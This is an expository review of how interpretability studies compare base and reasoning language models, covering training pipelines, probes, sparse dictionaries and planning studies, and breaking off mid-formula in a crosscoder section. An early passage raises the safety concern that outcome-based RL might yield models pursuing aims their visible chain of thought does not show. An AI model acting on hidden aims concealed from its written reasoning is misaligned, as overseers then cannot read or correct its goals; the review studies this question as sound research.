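# Confounds in interpretability comparisons of base and reasoning language models

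## What a base-versus-reasoning comparison is meant to show

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). A base model has learned only to predict the next token of existing text. A reasoning model is a base model trained further to write a long chain of thought, meaning intermediate steps in ordinary words, before it answers. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained networks. In one common study design, researchers record the internal states of a base model and a reasoning model and attribute the differences to reasoning training.

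Such a comparison might show whether a model plans, meaning that before it writes a passage it holds an internal state that represents where the passage is going and shapes the words leading there. Pretraining scores a model token by token against existing text, whereas outcome-based reinforcement learning (RL) scores only the final result, usually through an automatic check of the answer, and not how the model reaches it. This matters for AI safety because, if RL makes models more goal-directed, choosing steps for the sake of a later result, then more of it could produce systems whose behaviour depends on aims that their visible text need not show. It is not obvious that RL has this effect, since a network predicts human writing better if it tracks where the writer is heading, and a base model may therefore already plan. Finding a plan in a reasoning model thus proves little about the effect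 of RL until someone has shown that the reward created or strengthened the plan.

### How a reasoning model is made

The Allen Institute for AI has published an unusually full record of how it trained its Olmo 3 models, including the checkpoints (saved sets of weights) from each stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute built the base model by pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then mid-training on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve code, mathematics and question answering, and then training for a shorter stage on long documents. To turn the base model into the reasoning model Olmo 3 Think, the institute first applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce given texts, here synthetic examples with long thinking traces. It then applied preference tuning, in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers,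 and finally outcome-based RL. The institute also trained an ordinary chat assistant, Olmo 3 Instruct, through the same kinds of stage but without the thinking traces. Such training on instructions and preferences is usually called chat tuning. When a stronger "teacher" model writes the reasoning traces for the SFT stage, the procedure is called distillation.

Few of the models labeled "reasoning models" go through every stage in this order. For R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) skipped SFT and ran RL directly on the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base. Olmo 3 RL-Zero was trained the same way. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) lists other pipelines that have no online RL stage, in which a smaller student model learns from a fixed set of teacher traces, ranging from about 10,000 to more than a million.

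Training stages also merge. DeepSeek's main model, R1, alternates between SFT and RL, and its second SFT stage mixes about 600,000 reasoning examples with 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks. In the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final RL stage, R1 is trained both on rewards for correct answers and on helpfulness and harmlessness scores from separately trained reward models. Several developers have since gone further by combining multiple specialist models into one. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes SFT, then outcome-based RL, then "multi-teacher on-policy distillation", in which the student writes the text and several specialist teachers supply the target probabilities for each token. The pipeline in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) combines twelve such specialists, and the one in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) combines two. The final weights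 of these models reflect both rewards and teachers, and which of the two produced a given effect can't be determined by inspecting the weights alone.

The base model is a less neutral starting point than its name suggests. Mid-training has no standard definition, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out, and it often includes material that resembles the data used in later stages. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and thinking traces in their mid-training data. DeepSeek-AI did not deliberately add synthetic data, but it concedes that the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI models and that the base model had been exposed to a significant volume of reasoning traces. A comparison with such a base model measures what later training added to a network already trained on a good deal of worked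 reasoning.

### Two training objectives

Write p(y | x) for the probability that a model assigns to a text y after a prompt x. The two ways of training then look like this:

SFT: maximise the average of log p(y | x), with y taken from a fixed set of written examples.

Outcome-based RL: maximise the average of r(x, y), with y sampled from the model itself.

Here r is the reward, for instance 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Developers often subtract a penalty of β times the KL divergence between the model and an earlier version of itself. The KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

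*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) expresses the quantity that RL training increases as the average of A(x, y) · log p(y | x), where A, the advantage, is the reward of an answer relative to other answers to the same question. In this form, RL closely resembles SFT, differing in who wrote y and in the factor A. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples 16 answers per question and computes A by subtracting the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 are correct, each correct answer gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to training. With this kind of RL, a model therefore learns only from questions it already sometimes answers correctly, whereas SFT can push it towards text it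 would almost never have written.

Neither objective includes a term for planning. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that outcome-based RL reinforces any reasoning trace that leads to a correct answer. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) gives the ideal solution of the penalised objective as p*(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z, where p₀ is the model before RL and Z is a normalising constant. The exponential factor is the same for two correct answers with equal reward, so the ratio of their probabilities stays what it was in p₀, even if one was reached through a plan and the other by a lucky guess. At this optimum, planning becomes more common only if the traces that contain it succeed more often. Real networks share weights across questions and never reach the ideal solution, so RL could still strengthen planning, but we can't infer that it does from the form of the reward alone.

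The two kinds of training also tend to move a model by different amounts. To test whether this difference comes from the source of the text or the use of wrong answers, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter chat model on science questions with four methods. GRPO samples from the model and penalises wrong answers. A simpler variant also samples from the model but learns only from the correct answers, which amounts to SFT on the model's own successes. Both reached the same task performance as ordinary SFT with a much smaller KL divergence from the starting model. A fourth method, which penalised wrong answers but took its texts from outside, resembled SFT. In that setting, the difference was therefore due to the source of the text rather than the negative examples.

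The evidence on changes to the weights is less clear. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that 68.5% to 96% of parameters stayed exactly the same through RL, compared with 6% to 15% through SFT. In their own experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues traced this sparsity to bfloat16, a low-precision number format in which very small updates are lost to rounding. When they repeated the training in a more precise format, the sparsity disappeared and performance was identical. The difference in update size remains, and *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) also found that SFT makes much larger updates than RL. A distilled model, which is trained with SFT, therefore gives any method that searches for internal differences more to find, whether or not those differences relate to planning.

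### The tools

As a model processes text, each layer computes a vector, called an activation, at every token position. All the tools below work on these activations. "Model diffing" is the use of such tools to find and interpret differences between two related models.

A probe is a small classifier trained to recover a property from a model's activations, such as whether a statement is true or which word will end the line. High accuracy shows that the information is present, though the model may not use it. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found that probes could decode the truth of negated statements at or near ceiling in every model he tested, while several base models answered as if the information were missing.

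A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations while it runs, to see whether a behaviour follows. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) added such vectors to base models to bring out behaviours they had identified in reasoning models, such as checking a result. Steering changes the activations rather than only measuring them, so it gives evidence about causes that a probe cannot.

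A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can name. Dictionaries usually have many thousands of features, but Venhoff and colleagues limited theirs to between 5 and 50 to capture broad types of reasoning step.

A transcoder is also a sparse dictionary, but it predicts the output of one of the network's processing blocks (an MLP) from that block's input. It approximates a step of computation, whereas an SAE describes a state. Researchers can link transcoder features across layers to trace how an early feature contributes to a later word.

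A crosscoder is a single dictionary fitted jointly to the activations of two or more models. Each feature has a separate vector in each model, and a feature whose vector is close to zero in one model counts as specific to the other. Crosscoders are therefore the most direct of these tools for studying what reasoning training added.

### The causal question

Let M be some measure of planning that one of these tools yields, for example the accuracy with which a probe recovers a later word, or the change in the text when a researcher alters the state that seems to stand for it. The question a base-versus-reasoning comparison is meant to answer is then: what would M be if the same parent checkpoint had, or had not, received outcome-based RL, all else equal? The parent checkpoint is the exact set of weights from which the further training started. As a formula:

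R = M(parent with outcome-based RL) − M(same parent without it)

"All else equal" applies to the measurement as well as the training, so both models read the same prompt and the same text, and the researcher applies the same tool to both with the same accuracy. Because RL involves random sampling, R should be an average over repeated runs. Unlike a patient, who can never be observed both with and without a drug, a checkpoint can be copied, so researchers can in principle observe both sides of the formula if they do the training run.

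Most studies take two models that somebody else has already released and compute a plainer quantity, the difference D between the two values of M. That difference is a sum:

D = R + T + C + P + X + E + I

| Term | Contribution | What differs between the two sides |
|---|---|---|
| R | Outcome reward | Only the reasoning model received reward for correct results |
| T | Teacher text | The reasoning model learned from traces that another model wrote |
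| C | Chat tuning | The reasoning model also learned from instructions and preferences |
| P | Parent | The reasoning model started from weights other than the base model in the study |
| X | Prompt and text | The two models read different words during the recording |
| E | Tool error | The tool fits one model better than the other |
| I | Interactions | The combined effect departs from the sum of the separate ones |

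Each of the first six terms is the change in M that would result from altering that one thing alone, starting from the measurement on the base model. The last term is the remainder, so the equation holds by definition. A confound is any difference between the two models' measurements, other than the outcome reward, that changes M. Differences that don't affect M are harmless, as are influences that affect M equally in both measurements. Confounds can also be negative, so a study that finds no difference in planning has not shown that R is zero, because chat tuning might have weakened what the reward strengthened.

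Venhoff and colleagues compare, among others, the base model Llama-3.1-8B with a version that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The distilled student never received a reward, so R is zero for this pair, and any difference must come from the other terms in the sum. Reward did shape the teacher, but that influence reaches the student through distillation and so counts as part of T. The same study pairs Qwen2.5-7B with Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, which its developers trained by RL directly from the base model. That removes T and C as separate stages, though X and E still depend on how the researcher measures. X arises in *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025), which mapped each model's active attention heads on prompts built from that model's own style of answer. The base and reasoning models therefore read different openings, and some of the heads that appear only after training may be responding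 to the change of words. P can be impossible to remove when no base model has been released, as Ettinger and colleagues note is the case for Qwen 3 32B, a widely used reasoning model.

Intermediate checkpoints can help separate the effects of different training stages. Laubrock measured how well models could judge whether a person or an AI had written a text, and found that post-training made their answers worse on average. In the two models with a checkpoint for every stage, the change occurred during SFT. Someone with only the first and last checkpoints could as easily have attributed the change to RL.

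DeepSeek-AI's accuracy figures for AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, show that interactions can be large, at least for performance. RL directly on the base model raised accuracy from 15.6% to 77.9%, a gain of 62.3 points. Fine-tuning the same base model on a few thousand reasoning examples raised it to 59.0%, and RL from there raised it to 74.0%, a gain of 15 points. The comparison is imperfect because the second RL run also rewarded the model for keeping to one language, and because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, as it would have if the separate gains from fine-tuning and RL had simply added up. Even so, the effect of RL was about four times as large from the base model as from the fine-tuned one. There is no reason to expect a measure of planning to behave more simply, so any estimate of R has to be reported with the parent model it applies to.

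## What counts as a plan inside a model, and how it is measured

Researchers disagree about how to measure planning in a model. Some say a model has a plan when a probe can recover its later output from its earlier activations. Others also require that those activations cause the later output and shape the words leading up to it. Training could change one of these properties without changing the others, so two studies of the same pair of models could reach opposite conclusions about whether reasoning training strengthened planning.

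### Decoding later output

Pal and colleagues showed in *Future Lens* (2023) that a model's activations at one position carry information about tokens beyond the next one, but they did not call this planning. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025), Dong and colleagues probed a model's activations on the prompt to predict properties of the response it had not yet written, and they treated successful predictions as evidence of a plan.

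Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, object that this test is too easy to pass. If a model always outputs the same token or counts 0, 2, 4, 6, its future tokens are perfectly predictable, but it doesn't need to plan in either case.

A probe may also predict what comes later from traces of the prompt, even if the model has not worked it out. Researchers can check for this by giving the same task to a baseline without access to the activations. The probe's accuracy is evidence about the model only if it beats that baseline. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, tested whether a probe could recover the path that a model did not take in a small symbolic world. On a sealed test set, the probe scored 0.020, while a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice scored 0.195. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used a simpler baseline, a unigram model,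 which predicts tokens from their overall frequencies. On ordinary text, their probes were no better than this baseline at predicting the token eight places ahead, in any layer of the three models they examined.

Even a strong signal can be hard to interpret. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) asked two chat models to guess the heights of randomly chosen adults, 60 numbers in a row, and repeated this from 69 starting values. They fitted regressions that predicted later numbers from earlier activations. The fit worsened quickly as the distance between the activations and the predicted number increased. At a fixed distance of eight tokens, however, the fit improved as the list grew, until R² (the share of variance explained) reached nearly 0.8 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and almost 1.0 in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct.

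Yan and colleagues explain this with a Bayesian model. A prompt written by a person leaves the model uncertain, so its first plan relies mostly on general expectations, and it revises that plan as its own text fills the context. If they are right, the strength of a planning signal depends partly on who wrote the text in the model's context. But their results also fit the counting example. Both models always chose the most probable token, and if their lists became more regular over time, later numbers would have become easier to predict without any planning. A regression with several thousand activation dimensions and only 69 sequences to fit can also reach a high R² fairly easily.

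Hanna and Ameisen tested the decodability claim with an experiment similar to Dong and colleagues'. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. They then used a small probe to predict which of the four most common animals would appear, based on the activations at the last token of the prompt. The probe did fairly well on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.6 to 0.7 in nearly every layer. Its score came close to 0.6 on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B but stayed below 0.5 on the other Qwen3 models.

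They then replaced all the activations at that last token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the probe had found a plan there, the model should have switched to the second animal. Every model tested switched in fewer than 10% of cases, and in most cases the original animal still appeared. The intervention worked better on Llama-3-8B than on the Qwen3 models, and it could have missed information the model also stored at other positions. The sentences also gave little sign of preparation. For example, in "a small, curious fox", the words before "fox" would fit "cat" just as well.

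### Two causal conditions

The first causal evidence of planning in a language model came from a closed model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's line ended in "like a starving rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended in "a powerful habit" instead, so the intervention changed both the rhyme word and the words leading up to it.

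Hanna and Ameisen turned this result into a definition. Given an input of n tokens, a model is planning if it has an internal representation of a token or concept t that meets two conditions:

1. Forward planning: the representation causes the model to output t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1.
2. Backward planning: the representation causes the model to output a context that licenses t, meaning words that make t fit when it arrives.

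Their example is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. That would satisfy the first condition. The second would require the representation to cause the model to write "is", which is unlikely, since any model can predict "is" there without knowing the capital.

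### What the Qwen3 models do

Hanna and Ameisen tested the definition on instruction-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The tasks require choosing a small function word that depends on a content word after it. After "Someone who handles financial records is", for example, the correct next word is "an" only because "accountant" follows it. Their dataset has 458 such descriptions of professions and objects, of which 105 require "an". Every model had recall above 0.8 on "a". The two smallest always chose "a", even where "an" was correct, while the 14B model also exceeded 0.8 on "an". The smaller models often produced the right noun once the researchers supplied the correct article, so their errors were not simply due to not knowing the nouns.

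Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to trace which features contributed to the choice of article. They counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active just before the article and either promoted the coming noun or responded strongly to text containing it. Setting these features to zero in examples the model had got right lowered the probability of "an". Multiplying them by five in examples it had got wrong raised that probability sharply, including in the 4B and 8B models, while multiplying randomly chosen features did not help. Neither intervention had much effect where the answer was "a", the more common article, which a model can choose by default.

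The "accountant" feature might instead happen to push directly towards "an", with no intermediate computation. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features while holding all later features fixed. The effects were much weaker, and boosting the planning features hurt about as often as it helped. Most of the influence therefore passed through later features, such as ones that promote a particular article, as we would expect if the model were working back from a goal.

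The ability did not extend evenly to other tasks. A similar test with "is" and "are" worked, with planning features most common for small numbers. In Spanish, where the model had to choose "el" or "la" before a noun, recall of "la" never exceeded 0.6 and the interventions had little effect. In a Chinese test of ten sentences, swapping the planning features changed the measure word (which has to suit the noun) as expected in up to 52% of cases. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting where planning most reduces their training loss. If so, a base-versus-reasoning comparison on a single task could find a large difference or none, depending on the task.

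Planning a rhyming couplet requires looking further ahead. Given 985 opening lines, the 14B model completed about 60% with a true rhyme. Its circuits showed little planning at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that track position in the line caused the model to attend back to the last word of the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound.

Hanna and Ameisen then suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted those for another sound. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test backward planning, they removed the final word from the steered and original lines and compared how often the steered model completed each line with the new rhyme. The two rates were about the same, so although the steering had changed the intermediate words, the new words made the new rhyme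 no more likely than the old ones did.

The models showed some signs of planning over shorter distances. A few couplet circuits contained a feature for one specific word, such as "night", that became active before the phrase "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen boosted such features in unrelated children's stories, the models sometimes changed the words before the target word to fit it, such as writing that a girl "saw a cat in the night". Larger models did this more often, but even in the 14B model, only about 10% of outputs contained the target word, remained coherent up to that point and adapted the words before it.

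These results all come from instruction-tuned models. In an appendix, Hanna and Ameisen also tested the corresponding base models on two of the tasks, one involving articles and the other verbs. On the article task, base models with at least 1.7 billion parameters correctly chose "an" slightly more often than the tuned models. On the verb task, the tuned models did much better, and only they reached high recall on "is", although the base models could calculate the number of animals. Hanna and Ameisen attribute these results to the training data, because the article task resembles pretraining text, while the verb task involves arithmetic, which instruction tuning emphasises. They compared only the models' answers and did not trace circuits in the base models, so the comparison cannot show whether later training changed the planning features or how the models used them.

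Hanna and Ameisen suggest why RL might change plan representations. During pretraining, wrongly predicting "a" before "accountant" has little effect on later predictions, because the training text supplies the correct "an" and the model continues from there. In RL, the model continues from its own output, so an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. This might put more pressure on the model to plan. It is the clearest mechanism anyone in this literature has proposed, but they offer it as a hypothesis and did not test it.

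### Future-token encoding and precursor influence

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, give a definition that a program can largely check by itself. They use SAE features from Gemma-2-2B, a model from Google with two billion parameters. Suppose the model is about to write one token and will write a target token some way later. A feature at an earlier position counts as a plan for the target if it has two properties:

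- Future-token encoding: if one reads the feature's direction as a prediction over the vocabulary, the target is among the top K tokens.
- Precursor influence: if one subtracts a multiple of that direction from the activations and lets the model write on, the next token changes, at least one token between it and the target changes, and the target disappears.

A feature that encodes the target but has a causal effect only immediately before the target appears counts as improvisation. Nainani and colleagues set aside cases where the target has already appeared in the prompt as ambiguous, because the feature may only be retrieving it from there. They also set aside cases where the intervention reduces the output to nonsense, since that could happen with or without a plan.

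Precursor influence is a weaker requirement than backward planning. It requires only that the intermediate words change, while Hanna and Ameisen also require that the change suit the target. A model could therefore plan by the first definition but not the second. In the couplet experiment, steering Qwen3-14B changed both the intermediate words and the rhyme, which is close to what precursor influence requires, but the new words did not make the new rhyme any more likely.

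Checking every feature at every layer and position would be too expensive. With 26 layers, 16,384 features per layer and a text of 100 tokens, there are about 43 million candidates (Nainani and colleagues give 4.2 million, apparently a slip of a factor of ten). Their pipeline narrows the search as follows:

1. For the token the model is about to write, find the smallest set of features that preserves at least 60% of the original prediction when all the others are switched off. This leaves 20,000 to 30,000 candidates.
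2. Keep those that encode some future token, and group the ones that point to the same token from the same place. A group contains about 50 on average.
3. Suppress each group as a whole and check for precursor influence.
4. In the groups that pass, work backwards through the text to find the earliest point at which suppression still removes the target.
5. Check the remaining features for an effect immediately before the target, and label those that have one as improvisation.

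Because the features selected in the first step account for only part of the prediction, a negative result does not rule out a plan. The method would miss a plan represented by the unselected features or by something the SAE did not capture.

Nainani and colleagues first applied the pipeline to the couplet about the carrot. The instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes as well as Haiku's line did. None of its features met both criteria. The features promoting "habit" became causally relevant only at the final word, where they combined cues about sound with cues about compulsion from "had to grab". The smaller model improvised the rhyme where Haiku had planned, a difference that readers could not have detected from the text. The two models differ in size, developer and training, so this comparison cannot show which difference is responsible.

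### Base and instruct models on coding tasks

The same pipeline produced one of the few comparisons of planning across training stages. Nainani and colleagues could classify the instruction-tuned model's behaviour on 24 of 60 short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark. The model planned on 13 of those 24 and improvised on the other 11.

In one planning case, the model had to write code that sorts a list of pairs by their second element. Just after it wrote "sorted(marks", a feature was already promoting the "1" that it would need several tokens later to select that element. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing a comma, and the program failed its tests.

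They then gave the 24 problems to the base model:

| Tasks, by what the instruct model did | Instruct model solved | Base model solved |
|---|---|---|
| Planned (13 tasks) | 13 | 7 |
| Improvised (11 tasks) | 11 | 11 |

This result does not by itself show that instruction tuning specifically improves planning, because Nainani and colleagues chose the 60 problems because the instruct model had solved them. That choice guarantees the instruct model a perfect score and lowers the base model's relative score. Suppose two equally able models each solve half of a set of problems, and which problems one solves is unrelated to which the other solves. If a researcher keeps only the problems that the first model solved, the first model will score 100% and the second about 50%.

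This selection effect is largest for problems of middling difficulty, which one model may solve and the other miss. It does not disadvantage the base model on problems so easy that both models always solve them. All six of the base model's failures were on the 13 planning tasks, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, so the two groups of tasks probably differ in some way. They may differ in difficulty, which Nainani and colleagues did not match between the groups. A fairer test would use problems chosen without regard to whether either model solves them, including those that the base model solves and the instruct model does not.

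The internal evidence is more informative than the scores. Nainani and colleagues also ran the pipeline on the base model and found that it planned in "many cases", though they give no count. They describe two of its failures. In a problem about tetrahedral numbers, the base model had a plan for the correct token, "2", but a competing plan for a minus sign led to the wrong formula. When they suppressed the minus sign, the base model produced the correct answer. In a problem about forming the largest number from a list of digits, the instruct model planned to sort the digits, while the base model planned towards "max" and never sorted them. When they suppressed the instruct model's plan to sort, it gave the same wrong answer as the base model.

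Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning but does not create it. Their examples are good evidence that tuning does not create planning, since one clear case in a base model is enough to show that planning can arise in pretraining. The evidence that tuning refines planning is weaker because it rests on two hand-picked failures. The SAEs add some uncertainty, as they were trained on the base model and may miss plans in the instruct model. Nainani and colleagues expected both instruction tuning and RL to strengthen planning because both introduce goals that span several steps, but their comparison covers only instruction tuning and does not isolate the effect of an outcome reward.

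### When a signal has no effect

The study by Ma and Rui most clearly measures how far decodability and causal influence can diverge. They used 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they trained probes to predict the rhyme word of a couplet's second line from the activations at the line break, about eight tokens before that word. They compared these with probes on the first word of the second line. If the model prepares its rhyme at the line break, the line-break probes should do better.

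The probes had an advantage in the largest model of each family, and this advantage tended to grow with model size. In Gemma-3, it rose from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. Researchers relying on probes alone would have reported that planning emerges with scale in all three families.

Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break, in all layers at once, with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The second line took on the new rhyme 67% of the time in Gemma-3-27B, but at most 7% of the time in the other 13 models. When they instead replaced the activations at the last word of the first line, most models switched to the new rhyme, including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, each about three quarters of the time. These models kept taking the rhyme from that word and made almost no use of the copy that the probes had found at the line break. This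 agrees with the circuit that Hanna and Ameisen traced in the smaller Qwen3 models, which draws on the first line when the second is nearly complete.

In Gemma-3-27B, influence over the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break at around layer 30 of 62. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads, which are components that carry information between positions. These results come from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples for each. The experiment also measured only the final rhyme, so it tests forward planning but not backward planning. Earlier steering experiments in *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) are consistent with these results. Ma and Rui report that most open models of up to 30 billion parameters in that study relied on the last word of the line.

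It is unclear why only one model behaves differently. Size alone cannot explain it, since Llama-3.1-70B is much larger. Ma and Rui suggest architecture or training as causes, but they don't state whether they used base or instruction-tuned versions, so their results can't be used to attribute the difference to a particular training stage.

### Planning studies and the models they used

Few studies of planning include a model before and after RL. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) come close in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12 kinds of task, from counting problems to general knowledge, and then probed its chain of thought for the final answer, the next eight tokens and the total length of the reasoning. On tasks that need several explicit steps, the probes could read the answer only at the very end. In one such task, the model had to decide whether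 a digit occurred an even or odd number of times. The probe scored 0.51, about chance, after the second-to-last digit and 0.97 after the last.

Xu and colleagues describe this as a short planning horizon. Their measure may be too narrow for that conclusion, since a model can plan to go through the digits one by one before it has computed the total. They also tried to predict the length of the reasoning from its first tokens, which comes closer to testing for a plan of the steps. The predictions were unreliable for most tasks. They were good for the counting task, but there the length of the reasoning follows the length of the input, which is available to the model.

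Xu and colleagues compared their GRPO-trained model with Qwen3-32B, an unrelated model more than four times its size, and found the GRPO-trained model's upcoming tokens easier to predict. But the GRPO-trained model also wrote far shorter chains of thought, roughly 1,000 characters against more than 10,000, and shorter, more regular text is easier to predict in any model. Isolating the effect of the RL training would require comparing the GRPO-trained model with its parent checkpoint, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Xu and colleagues have released their code, data and models, so another group could run the same probes on the parent.

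Two other studies compare models with different training, but neither measures how training on a reward affects internal plans. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) compares a model after SFT with the same model after further RL, and reports that the RL-trained version more often finds a correct answer in up to 64 attempts. The model reasons in continuous vectors instead of words, which the paper calls "latent planning". The evidence is the success rate, which cannot show whether a representation of a later step guides the earlier ones. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measures how much information internal states hold about correct branches that the model did not take. It compares models labelled NTP and MTP, the usual abbreviations for next-token and multi-token prediction. On the longer version of one task, the MTP model was more accurate (85% against 60%) and held somewhat more information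 about the untaken branches relative to decoys, although the uncertainty was large. This suggests that the training objective can affect such representations, but neither label denotes training on a reward.

None of the studies in the table below measures a plan representation in both a parent checkpoint and its descendant after outcome-based RL.

| Study | Models | Evidence of planning | Parent compared with its own RL-trained descendant? |
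|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Suppressing features for the rhyme word | No, one model |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, base and instruct | Future-token encoding and precursor influence | No, base against instruct, with no outcome-based RL stage isolated |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B, instruction-tuned | Forward and backward planning, tested on transcoder features | No, and base models on task answers only |
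| Ma and Rui | Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, 0.6B to 70B | Probes, then replacement of activations | No, comparison by size and family |
| Yan and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | Regression on activations | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after GRPO, Qwen3-32B | Probes on the chain of thought | No, descendant set beside an unrelated model |
| *Internal Planning in Language Models* | Models labelled NTP and MTP | Information about branches not taken | No, comparison of two prediction objectives |
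| *Beyond Imitation* | One latent-reasoning model, after SFT and after RL | Correct answers within up to 64 attempts | Yes, but by success rate only |

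## Studies that use distilled models in place of RL-trained ones

Many comparisons of base and reasoning models use reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, none of which were trained with outcome-based RL. These studies can show what changes inside a network when it learns to reproduce another model's reasoning traces. Researchers often describe the results as effects of reasoning training in general, which can lead readers to treat them as evidence about RL.

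### How DeepSeek made the distilled models

R1 and R1-Zero each have 671 billion parameters. Few academic groups can run a model that large while recording its activations, let alone train a sparse dictionary on them. When DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, it also released the weights of six smaller models, built from open Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-R1* presents them partly as a resource for studying the mechanisms behind long chains of thought. They also performed well for their size. NVIDIA, which hosts the 7-billion-parameter model, repeats the claim that distilling a large model's reasoning patterns works better than running RL on a small one.

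DeepSeek fine-tuned the six smaller models on the data from R1's second SFT stage. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that these models received SFT but no RL. For the reasoning part of the data, DeepSeek sampled several responses to each question from a checkpoint taken after R1's first RL stage and kept only the correct ones. It also removed chains of thought that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks. With general examples added, the dataset had 804,745 texts, about half of them mathematics and a quarter code, with an average length of 5,355 tokens.

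Both the reward and earlier fine-tuning influenced these traces. Before the first RL stage, DeepSeek had fine-tuned the model on several thousand examples of conversational thinking, and its style guidelines specified short paragraphs and a natural, informal tone. Some of the "Hmm" and "Wait" that interpretability researchers study may therefore reflect the developers' style preferences. The reasoning traces also came from a checkpoint that had not yet gone through R1's final RL stage, so the students could not inherit anything that stage added.

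### What the base model already represents

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. They had R1-Distill-Llama-8B write reasoning traces for 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked where it backtracked. They then ran the same traces through the distilled model and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and computed a steering vector from each:

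v = (mean activation shortly before backtracking) − (mean activation over all traces)

The vector worked best when taken from layer 10 at 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, which is usually around the start of the preceding sentence.

Adding the base model's vector to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" far more often, and the distilled model's own vector had about the same effect. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 would mean the same direction. The base model therefore already had a direction associated with upcoming backtracking, but adding either vector to the base model did not make it backtrack.

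This direction is at most part of the mechanism behind backtracking. It was active across much of the text, often with no backtracking nearby, and the distilled model sometimes backtracked without it. Adding random noise also made "wait" more common, though much less than the steering vector did. Ward and colleagues present their result mainly as proof that such a representation exists.

A state that precedes a word by about ten tokens and makes it more likely resembles a plan. It would not meet Nainani and colleagues' definition of one, because the direction does not point to "wait" in the vocabulary, and Ward and colleagues did not test whether it shapes the words in between. Ward and colleagues suspect the direction represents something more abstract. The base model was also reading text that the distilled model had written, so the direction could represent a property of that text, such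 as a doubtful claim, rather than anything the base model was about to do.

Ward and colleagues conclude that "reasoning finetuning" repurposes representations from the base model. Their data support this for SFT on DeepSeek's traces. They list the use of a single model as a limitation and call for tests on other model families and sizes. A test on another training method is needed just as much, because their experiment does not show whether RL would connect the same direction to backtracking.

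### What distillation adds

In March 2025, Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, looked for features that a distilled model has and its base model lacks. They trained crosscoders with 32,768 features on distilled Qwen models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters and the matching base models. The training text was half R1 reasoning traces and half general text, 400 million tokens in all. They then compared the length of each feature's vector in the two models:

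N = ‖d_distilled‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_distilled‖)

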